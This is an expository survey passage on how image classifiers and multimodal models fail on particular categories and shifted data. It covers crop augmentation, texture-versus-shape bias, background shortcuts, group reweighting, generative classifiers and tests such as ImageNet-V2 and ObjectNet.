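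Methods that raise a classifier's average accuracy can lower its accuracy on some categories. The best-studied case is data augmentation, which alters the training images at random to give the model more variety. In random cropping, the training program cuts out part of each image, enlarges it to the standard size and keeps the original label. By default, the crop may be as small as 8% of the image.

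In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each of several minimum crop sizes. As the crops got smaller, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm can carry over to other tasks. When they reused the networks on a wildlife collection with 10,000 categories, accuracy on one category was 70% if the original training had no cropping and 30% if it did. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change the images, also helped some categories and hurt others.

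Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how cropping training pictures can make a classifier confuse related categories. A small crop from a picture of a car may contain only a wheel but still be labeled "car". After training on enough of these crops, the model starts to label pictures in the "wheel" category as "car", so its accuracy on wheels falls even though nothing is wrong with the training pictures of wheels.

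The average barely registers the loss because so few categories suffer it. The table compares two of their settings for ResNet-50.

| Smallest crop allowed | All 1,000 categories | The 50 worst-hit categories | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the picture | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| 8% of the picture | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |

The 50 categories make up a twentieth of the test, so their loss of 5.2 points lowers the average by only about 0.26 points. The gain on the other 950 raises it by about 2.4 points.

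Much of the apparent harm from cropping comes from the labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored the same models with ReaL's multiple labels, the 50 categories lost about one point instead of five, and the number of categories that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37. Barn spiders, the most striking of the original examples, did best with the strongest cropping. In many cases, cropping had only changed which of two acceptable names the model gave.

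Kirichenko and colleagues classified the confusions in the worst-affected categories, leaving out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable. About 53% were between lookalikes, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between near-synonyms. The last 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, and appeared only with strong cropping.

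Turning off cropping for the categories that suffer makes things worse. Balestriero and colleagues had tried it without success, and when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on the 50 worst-hit categories dropped to 43.0%. The wheel example suggests that this happens because the misleading crops come from pictures of cars, not wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues then cropped less in the 50 categories that models had begun to assign to the wrong images more often. This raised accuracy on the worst-hit categories from 53.9% to 56.3%, recovering less than half of the loss, and lowered average accuracy by about 0.1 points.

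Newer designs seem less vulnerable. Using a statistical test, Balestriero and colleagues found evidence that cropping failed to raise accuracy in 4.5% of categories for ResNet-50, compared with only 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. But Kirichenko and colleagues still found similar categories losing accuracy in a small vision transformer.

Zhu and colleagues observed that images in the weak categories produce more widely scattered features. To improve accuracy on these categories, their training method requires the correct category's score to exceed the others by a larger margin when its features are scattered, and it also pulls the features of each category closer together. With one pretrained vision transformer, accuracy on the hardest third of ImageNet's categories rose from 62.7% to 66.1%, while accuracy on the easiest third rose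 from 94.5% to 94.8%. Some of the remaining gap of almost 29 points must come from the labels, since Zhu and colleagues used the original ones, and a classifier can hardly do well by those labels on a category that has a near-duplicate.

Artificial training images can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between rare and common categories. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) describes a test on pet breeds, some with few training pictures. Without augmentation, accuracy was 12.8 points lower on the rare breeds than on the common ones. Ordinary augmentation widened that gap by 15.7%, to nearly 15 points. Images from FastGAN, a small image generator, widened it by 20.7%, and accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30.0%. Images from an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, another generator, narrowed the gap to 11.1 points. Each result is based on only three training runs.

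### Making a multimodal model choose among 1,000 names

A multimodal model answers in free text, so it chooses from a fixed list of categories only if the tester supplies one. Kisel and colleagues showed how much the model's score depends on the test method. The usual method is multiple choice, with four names in the prompt, one of which is the image's label. A harder method is to put all 1,000 ImageNet names in the prompt and ask for the one that best describes the main object. The tester can also let the model describe the object in its own words, then use a separate text network to find the ImageNet name whose vector is most similar to the description's.

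The table gives accuracy on the original labels. The first three rows cover the same 625 images, one per category, and the last three cover all 31,250 images in those categories.

| How the model answers | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four names, the wrong ones random | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Four names, the wrong ones often confused with the label | 90.7% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
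| All 1,000 names | 74.7% | 64.2% | 42.6% |
| All 1,000 names, exact answers only | 75.4% | 63.9% | 43.4% |
| All 1,000 names, other answers converted to the nearest name | 76.4% | 66.7% | 52.7% |
| Own words, converted to the nearest name | 70.9% | 68.7% | 62.0% |

Random alternatives make the test far too easy. A model that can't tell a violin from a cello will still pick "cello" if the other options are a tractor, a goldfish and a pizza. GPT-4o's 99.6% is suspiciously high. According to Kisel and colleagues' own relabelling, 88 of the 625 images contain nothing that matches the original label. GPT-4o was marked wrong on only two or three images, so it must have chosen the incorrect original label for at least 85 of the 88, presumably because the other three options were even less plausible.

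When told to choose from the full list, the models sometimes gave a name that wasn't on it. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier studies counted all such answers as errors. Replacing each one with the nearest listed name made about a third of GPT-4o's and 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's correct, which explains LLaVA-OneVision's large gain in the table.

Some of these off-list answers are better than anything on the list. GPT-4o called one bird a seagull, which isn't an ImageNet category, while the annotators had settled for "albatross". Both models also gave off-list answers more often when the picture showed none of the 1,000 categories. GPT-4o did so for 16.4% of these pictures and LLaVA-OneVision for 42.5%. About 6% of GPT-4o's off-list answers amounted to "I don't know", which an ordinary classifier can't output.

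Other details of the set-up affect accuracy as much as the choice of method. Testers often send several images in one request to save money. With ten images per request instead of one, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2%, while that of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL stayed about the same. But when all the images in a request came from one category, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, because the models tended to repeat one answer for the whole set. When Kisel and colleagues asked for a category's number instead of its name, accuracy on the same pictures fell from 64.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision.

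## Texture, shape and background as cues

A network might recognise a cow by its outline, its hide, the grass it stands on or the farmer next to it. Top-1 accuracy doesn't show which of these cues a network uses, but the cues it uses determine which new images it will get wrong.

### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

Suppose a classifier has two cues for telling cows from camels. The background, grass or sand, matches the label in 95% of the training images. The animal's shape, as the network measures it, matches in only 90%, because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. Cows and camels are equally common, and the two cues' errors are independent.

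The most accurate way to combine independent cues is to weight each one by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

If the cues disagree, the classifier always follows the background, because 2.94 is more than 2.20. It therefore gives the same answers as a classifier that uses the background alone, and 95% of them are right. It would also get 95% right on test images from the same source, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

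In a new collection where the background is unrelated to the animal, accuracy falls to 50%. In half the images, the background and the shape indicate the same animal, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. In the other half they conflict, and the classifier is right only 10% of the time because it follows the background. A classifier that used only shape would still have been right 90% of the time across the whole collection.

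Training worked as intended in this example. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.33 with shape alone, 0.20 with background alone and 0.12 with both, so training that minimises the loss will use both. Adding shape to background lowers the loss without changing any answers. It only adjusts the confidence, to 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict. Real images offer more than two cues. If the animal's coat were another independent cue that was right 90% of the time, shape and coat together would outweigh the background (log-odds of 4.39 against 2.94).

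Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source but fails on images that differ systematically from them. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the stars and moons swapped corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data marked shape as the intended rule. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

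"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also describes a more serious case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was there.

### Texture against shape

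Texture is part of the object, unlike grass or a metal token. Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, and using it is a flaw only if the classifier ignores all other cues.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set texture and shape against each other. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The ingredients were 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four convolutional networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers merged the networks' 1,000 categories into the same 16 and calculated

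shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

The shape bias was 95.9% for people but only 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 usually called a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches without using how distant parts of the image relate. With patches of just 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A BagNet trained and tested on these pictures reached only 10.0%. A network can therefore reach fairly high accuracy on ordinary ImageNet without learning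 overall shape, which may explain why networks trained on it tend to rely on texture.

Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% but lowered its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both sets and then again on the ordinary one reached 76.7%. The same design can learn to use either texture or shape, depending on the training images.

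### Three faults in the cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict images became the standard test of how networks use shape and texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test is unreliable, and its criticisms affect how to read the 2018 figures.

Many of the images are hard to recognise. Style transfer does not control how much of each cue remains, and a keyboard repainted with elephant skin barely looks like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

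The formula also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. A model that identifies 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 8% and 2%. Anything that damages texture recognition proportionally more than shape recognition therefore raises the shape bias. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, ImageNet accuracy fell and the shape bias rose, although separate measurements showed that the networks were getting worse at using both cues.

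The third fault is the short list of categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that allows only cats and dogs records "cat". When Kim and colleagues scored convolutional networks with all categories available, the networks on average named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. With the restricted list, the same networks named the shape for 20% of the same images and the texture for 30%. By the 2018 formula, those averages imply a shape bias of about 16% with all categories and 40% with the restricted list.

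Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. A model's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct category's position in the model's full ranking, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For a standard ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 when measured with the cue-conflict images.

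That is strong evidence that ResNet-50 can use shape, but it doesn't show which cue the model follows when shape and texture conflict, because REFINED-BIAS never tests that case. The balance of 0.49 also depends on the ten shape categories being about as hard to recognize as the ten texture categories. Kim and colleagues chose and checked the images with this in mind, but they concede that removing every trace of shape from a texture is still an open problem.

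The BagNet result still holds because it doesn't depend on the cue-conflict images. The finding that training can shift a network towards shape also holds. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 32 versions of ResNet-50, methods that disrupt texture during training raised the preference for shape on the new test too. Versions with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at using both cues. However, the 2018 figures for the size of the bias no longer hold, and neither does the idea that ImageNet networks mostly ignore shape.

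### Recognising outlines

A silhouette removes texture. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks were much worse than people at naming silhouettes, but they warned that the networks had never been trained on such images. Multimodal models have probably been trained on many. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 of these models on white silhouettes against a black background, scaled to at most 200 pixels on the longer side. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 models with openly available weights.

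| Images | Categories | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects with distinctive outlines | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| Common objects in varied poses (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| Objects with intricate edges (DIS5K) | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| Thin objects (ThinObject5K) | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% |

Baranwal and colleagues conclude that the models depend on texture and don't understand geometry. But accuracy on the thin objects fell by only a point, which counts against so broad a conclusion. The models can evidently use an outline when it makes up most of the object. For other objects, a silhouette removes colour, background and inner contours as well as texture, and some bird species may be impossible to identify without their plumage. Baranwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the low resolution may have caused some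 of the errors.

The hardest test by Baranwal and colleagues consists of 1,160 Pokémon from the video games. GPT-4.1 named 79.0% of them in colour and 49.5% in silhouette. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2% to 23.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 53.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 27.6% to 27.4%. (Newer models have since replaced all four.) The best open model managed 3.1%. The researchers estimate that dedicated fans can name about 70% of the silhouettes from the first generation of games, which supplies a fifth of the test, and near zero from later generations. By that estimate, a fan would name roughly 14% of all the silhouettes, far fewer than the two best models.

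### Background and companions

The best-known example of background dependence comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service on three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, the most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

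Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on a larger set of pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on other pictures from those cameras and on pictures from nine new ones. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall. When they trained and tested on crops of the animals instead, the rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%.

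Cropping removed more than half the errors at both kinds of site, so the rest of the scene was contributing to them. But the error rate on cropped images was still more than twice as high at new sites, so scenery can't be the whole explanation. The sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, which all affect how the animal itself looks in the image, and a crop still includes some of the background.

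Other objects in an image can also mislead a system. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A strong detector of the time missed the elephant in many positions and called it a chair in one. It also failed to detect a cup and some books that it had found in the original photograph, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

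To see how common such effects were, Rosenfeld and colleagues slid pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and compared the detector's boxes before and after. By a fairly loose standard (a matching score below 0.5), the pasted object disturbed the other detections in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% of the positions where it didn't cover any other detected object. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering other objects, which makes it much less mysterious than it seems in the elephant pictures.

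Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The cut-out has sharp edges unlike those in natural photographs. Non-maximum suppression can spread a local change, because when one box disappears, a neighbouring box that it had suppressed may appear. Features from outside an object can also affect its classification. In one test, a detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Tsotsos explains in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that by the top of the network, any feature can interfere with any output.

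Multimodal models also rely on which objects and scenes usually appear together. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and replaced the object in each question, keeping the photograph and the correct answer the same. The new object was either present but unexpected, such as a vehicle at a baseball field, or absent but plausible, such as a sheep in a rural scene with a cow. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. Random guessing would score about 50.

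Context may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues attribute it entirely to context because the photographs were identical, but the questions were about different objects, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or harder to see. The same doubt applies to their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, because they drew the unexpected objects from the smaller half of those in each picture. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on the benchmark, and the best model scored 79.6.

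### Cutting away the surroundings

Volkov and colleagues ran a larger test using the boxes that ReImageNet's annotators drew. They cut out all 96,051 boxed objects and classified each one separately. The table compares the results with accuracy on whole images, scored with the corrected labels. "Expanded crops" extend an object's box as far as possible without touching another box.

| Model | Whole image | Largest object only | Every object | Expanded crops |
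|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 69.2% | 78.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |

EVA-02 loses 33.5 points of accuracy when it has to classify every object from a tight crop, DINOv3 loses 32.3, and SigLIP2 loses 19.3. Gemma 4, the only multimodal model in the test, loses only 15.7, but its accuracy on whole images is much lower, so it is less than two points ahead of EVA-02 on the crops.

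Much of the 33-point loss comes from having to identify every object, rather than from missing context. Given a whole picture of a desk, a model can name just the monitor, but with crops it must also identify the mouse. Counting only the largest object in each image reduces the loss to 10.8 points for EVA-02 and 5.6 for Gemma 4. This comparison still puts crops at a disadvantage, because the largest object is often not the one a model would have named. EVA-02 recognises at least one cropped object in 92.2% of images, slightly more than its accuracy on whole images, though it gets several attempts when an image contains several objects.

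Small objects also contain little detail. One that fills 2% of a 500-by-375 photograph has about 3,750 pixels, which the software has to enlarge to the 448-by-448 input size of this version of EVA-02. The enlarged picture is blurred and unlike anything in ImageNet's training set. Volkov and colleagues consider this a likely reason supervised models do worst, because those models learned from whole images.

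The expanded crops suggest that context also matters. They cover 82% of the picture on average, compared with 33% for the tight crops, and EVA-02 scores 20 points higher on them. Expanding a crop adds no detail to the object, so the gain could come from the surroundings or from more natural framing. It could also come from easier objects, because Volkov and colleagues left every box that overlapped another out of the expanded set, which reduced the number to 38,628 and may have removed the harder cases. To isolate the effect of context, they would have had to keep each object at its original size and blank out only the rest of the picture.

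In all three crop tests, the supervised models and DINOv3 lose the most accuracy, the image-text models lose less, and Gemma 4 loses the least. The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

### When the background is worth using

An object's surroundings are often legitimate evidence of what it is. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. One has a festival in the background, so the cream is probably body paint, while the other shows a woman in a bikini on a beach, so it is probably sunscreen. Nobody could tell which was which without the background. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to treating every link between object and background as spurious. They cite an experiment, which they attribute to Taesiri and colleagues, on part of ImageNet. A classifier trained only on backgrounds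 correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong.

One method classifies an object both with and without its background. A detector proposes boxes and scores each one by how likely it is to contain an object of any kind. The classifier labels the crop from each box, and the program picks the crop with the highest product of box score and classifier confidence. The program then multiplies the classifier's confidence on the whole image by the highest box score in the picture, and keeps the label with the larger product.

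Two examples with CLIP show why both the crop and the whole picture are useful. CLIP labeled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labeled the whole picture "car" with 80%. It labeled an apple "tennis ball" with 89% confidence in the whole picture, but "apple" with 99% in the crop. The combined method was right both times. Across the test sets, it came close to the better of the two views, and often beat it, without any retraining. Because it depends on the confidence values, it fails if the misleading view gets the higher confidence.

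### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Another remedy is to change the training objective. To test this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes, usually matching waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

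An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. It had scored 100% on the training images for all four combinations, so it must have fitted the 56 exceptions among them without learning a rule that worked on new images.

Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the highest average loss among the four groups instead of the average loss over all images. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst. In the cow and camel example, if each animal counted equally on grass and on sand, the background's log-odds would be ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and the classification would depend only on shape.

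Reweighting works poorly by itself because a large network can fit every training image, leaving almost no loss to correct in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping, either of which prevents a perfect fit.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
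| Reweighted | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Reweighted, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Reweighted, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Stopping training early without reweighting led to very low accuracy on the worst group, because the network learned the common combinations first. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Accuracy on its worst group was 41.1% with reweighting alone and 88.3% with both reweighting and early stopping.

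The method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and to record the background of every training image. Its gains may also hold in fewer conditions than they appear to. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the rare group, and most of the methods it compares then lose considerable accuracy on their worst group. One method that had slightly outperformed competing methods on the original images dropped by about 35%.

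Methods that don't require knowing the shortcut have usually achieved less. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) inserted a fixed block from a language model between a network's visual features and its final layer, hoping it would favour more meaningful features. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 20.2%, a large relative gain but still far below the 50% expected from guessing between two categories.

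### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report much larger gains without any information about the groups. An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is, given the image. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is, given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(label | image) ∝ p(image | label) × p(label)

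For pictures, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, which learns to remove random noise from images of a given category. To classify a bird, the program adds noise to the photograph and has the model predict that noise twice, once assuming the bird is a waterbird and once assuming it is a landbird. It repeats this with many noise samples and picks the category with the smaller average error.

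An ordinary classifier can bring its loss on most Waterbirds images close to zero by using the background, after which it learns little from them. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird, so it can keep learning from typical images. Li and colleagues checked this on a text benchmark by measuring how strongly each example pushed the model's weights to change. For typical examples, this effect soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

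They compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, each with an ordinary test and a harder one.

| Benchmark | Harder test | Ordinary classifier, ordinary test | Ordinary classifier, harder test | Generative classifier, ordinary test | Generative classifier, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
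| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region at a later time | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst group | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five harder tests, including against three methods designed to avoid shortcuts, but its lead varied widely. None of the three methods got above 33% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, however, one that balances the categories reached 68.9% on the worst group and was more accurate than the generative classifier on the ordinary test. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost almost 11 on the ordinary test.

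The Waterbirds result is not comparable to the higher 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got by reweighting, because they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and used group labels. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch without using group labels, even to choose settings. Their generative image model was also about 15 times the size of a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

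The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. The program has to run the diffusion model several times for each category. This is manageable with two kinds of bird, but ImageNet would require thousands of runs per image, which Li and colleagues call impractical at present.

A generative classifier would not solve the cow and camel example either, because a perfect generative model of those two cues would give the same log-odds and follow the background just as often. The approach can help only if the object is the more reliable cue and ordinary training does not fully use it. Li and colleagues found this in simulated data, using simple linear versions of both methods. The generative method learned to ignore the shortcut from as few as 16 examples when the object's own feature separated the categories cleanly. But it did worse than the ordinary method, with or without the shortcut,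 when they made that feature four times as variable.

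## How accuracy changes on new viewpoints, styles and collections

A cow on a beach is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images people use it on. An odd camera angle, a blurred lens or an artist's drawing can also cause a shift, and so can collecting the same kind of photograph a second time. Accuracy usually falls, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model. Many of the best-known figures come from networks that are now five to eight years old.

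### What a low test error guarantees

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, published in 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a two-category classifier can do on new data. If training picks the classifier from a set H, then

error on new data ≤ error on source data + ½d + λ

The source data is the collection the classifier learned from. The term d measures how much the two collections differ for the classifiers in H. Two of these classifiers may disagree on a larger share of the images in one collection than in the other, and half of d is the largest such gap for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and new error that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large if the labels conflict. If one collection labels feather boas "quill" and the other labels them "feather boa", no classifier can match both labels.

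In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose H holds only two classifiers, one that uses the background and one that uses the animal's shape. The background classifier is wrong on 5% of the source images and on 50% of the new ones, where background and animal are unrelated. The shape classifier is wrong on 10% of both, so λ is the sum of its two error rates, 20%. The two classifiers disagree on 14% of the source images and 50% of the new ones, so half of d is the difference, 36%. The upper limit on the background classifier's error on the new images is therefore 5 + 36 + 20 = 61%, compared with a true error of 50%.

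The limit for the shape classifier is 66%, although its error stays at 10%. Since d and λ are the same for every classifier in H, the formula ranks classifiers only by their source error, and here it gives the wrong one the lower limit. A low test error makes only the first term small. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate d, but estimating λ requires labels for the new images, which people usually don't have. With a large neural network, H is so flexible that d tends to be close to its maximum, and the limit then allows almost any error. The theorem explains what can go wrong, but finding out how accurate a model is on a new kind of image requires testing it on those images.

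### Models that tie on the test but not elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues named a related problem in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Often, many different models do equally well on the training and test data, and chance details such as the random starting weights decide which one training produces. The researchers trained copies of one network that differed only in such details. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied more on damaged images, such as pixelated ones.

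Networks with different designs and training data can also tie on ImageNet but differ on other images, so a user can't choose between them for a particular job from that score alone. *DINOv3* (2025) compares twelve image networks by training a simple classifier on the features of each. Two of them, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP, both score 87.9% on ImageNet. EVA-CLIP leads by 81.6% to 74.5% on a set of photographs selected for their difficulty, while AIMv2 leads by 67.1% to 64.0% on sketches.

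A network with higher ImageNet accuracy can do worse on a new task. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer versions of 20 public networks. The newer version of RegNet_Y 1.6GF, a small convolutional network, is more accurate on ImageNet, at 80.9% compared with 78.0%. But a simple classifier trained on its features to identify types of aircraft was only 25.9% accurate, compared with 42.8% for one trained on the older version's features.

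### Collecting the test again

The mildest shift is a repeat of the original collection, such as ImageNet-V2. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. PNASNet, the best model in the comparison, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Small differences in how people had selected the photographs were a more likely cause of the drop than years of tuning on the same validation images, which could have made models look better than they were. The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new set, and models with higher scores on the old set tended to lose slightly less. Another version of the new set included only the photographs that annotators most consistently matched to the category, and on that version the models regained the lost accuracy.

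Current models lose less accuracy than earlier ones. In the *DINOv3* comparison, DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 7 points. Some of that drop must come from wrong labels in ImageNet-V2.

A classifier's accuracy can fall by different amounts on different newly collected versions of the same test set. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network that scored 95.3% on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. It scored 88.5% on one later version and 82.2% on another.

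### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019 as a collection that deliberately varies how objects appear in photographs. They asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, so an oven glove might lie on a bathroom floor. The collection has about 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). The ImageNet models of the time lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet.

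Borji replied in 2021 that much of this loss came from giving the classifier the whole scene, as the original test did, rather than from the angle or room. The photographs often show several objects, but the classifier can name only one. When Borji cropped each photograph to the object, accuracy improved by around 20% to 30%, although the models still did far worse than on ImageNet. Cropping also removes most of the misleading background, so the experiment can't separate the effects of clutter and background.

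A newer model has surpassed those scores. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report that the largest version of their image-text model scored 88.2% on the 113 shared categories and 79.0% on all 313. Size helped a lot, as the smallest version, with about a twentieth as many parameters in its image network, scored 71.9% on the shared categories.

The same model does much worse on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from families with very different incomes around the world. On the dataset's 58 categories, the largest version gets 62.3% and the smallest 52.1%, so increasing the model's size added about 10 points, compared with 16 on ObjectNet. Part of the shortfall may come from vague category names. A stove in a poor rural home can also be a very different object from the stoves common on the web, whereas the oven glove in ObjectNet is an ordinary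 one in an unusual place.

### Objects in unusual poses

Computer graphics let researchers turn an object to any angle without changing anything else. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 traffic objects, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain grey background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, identified 83% of the ordinary views. With random positions and rotations, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.1%.

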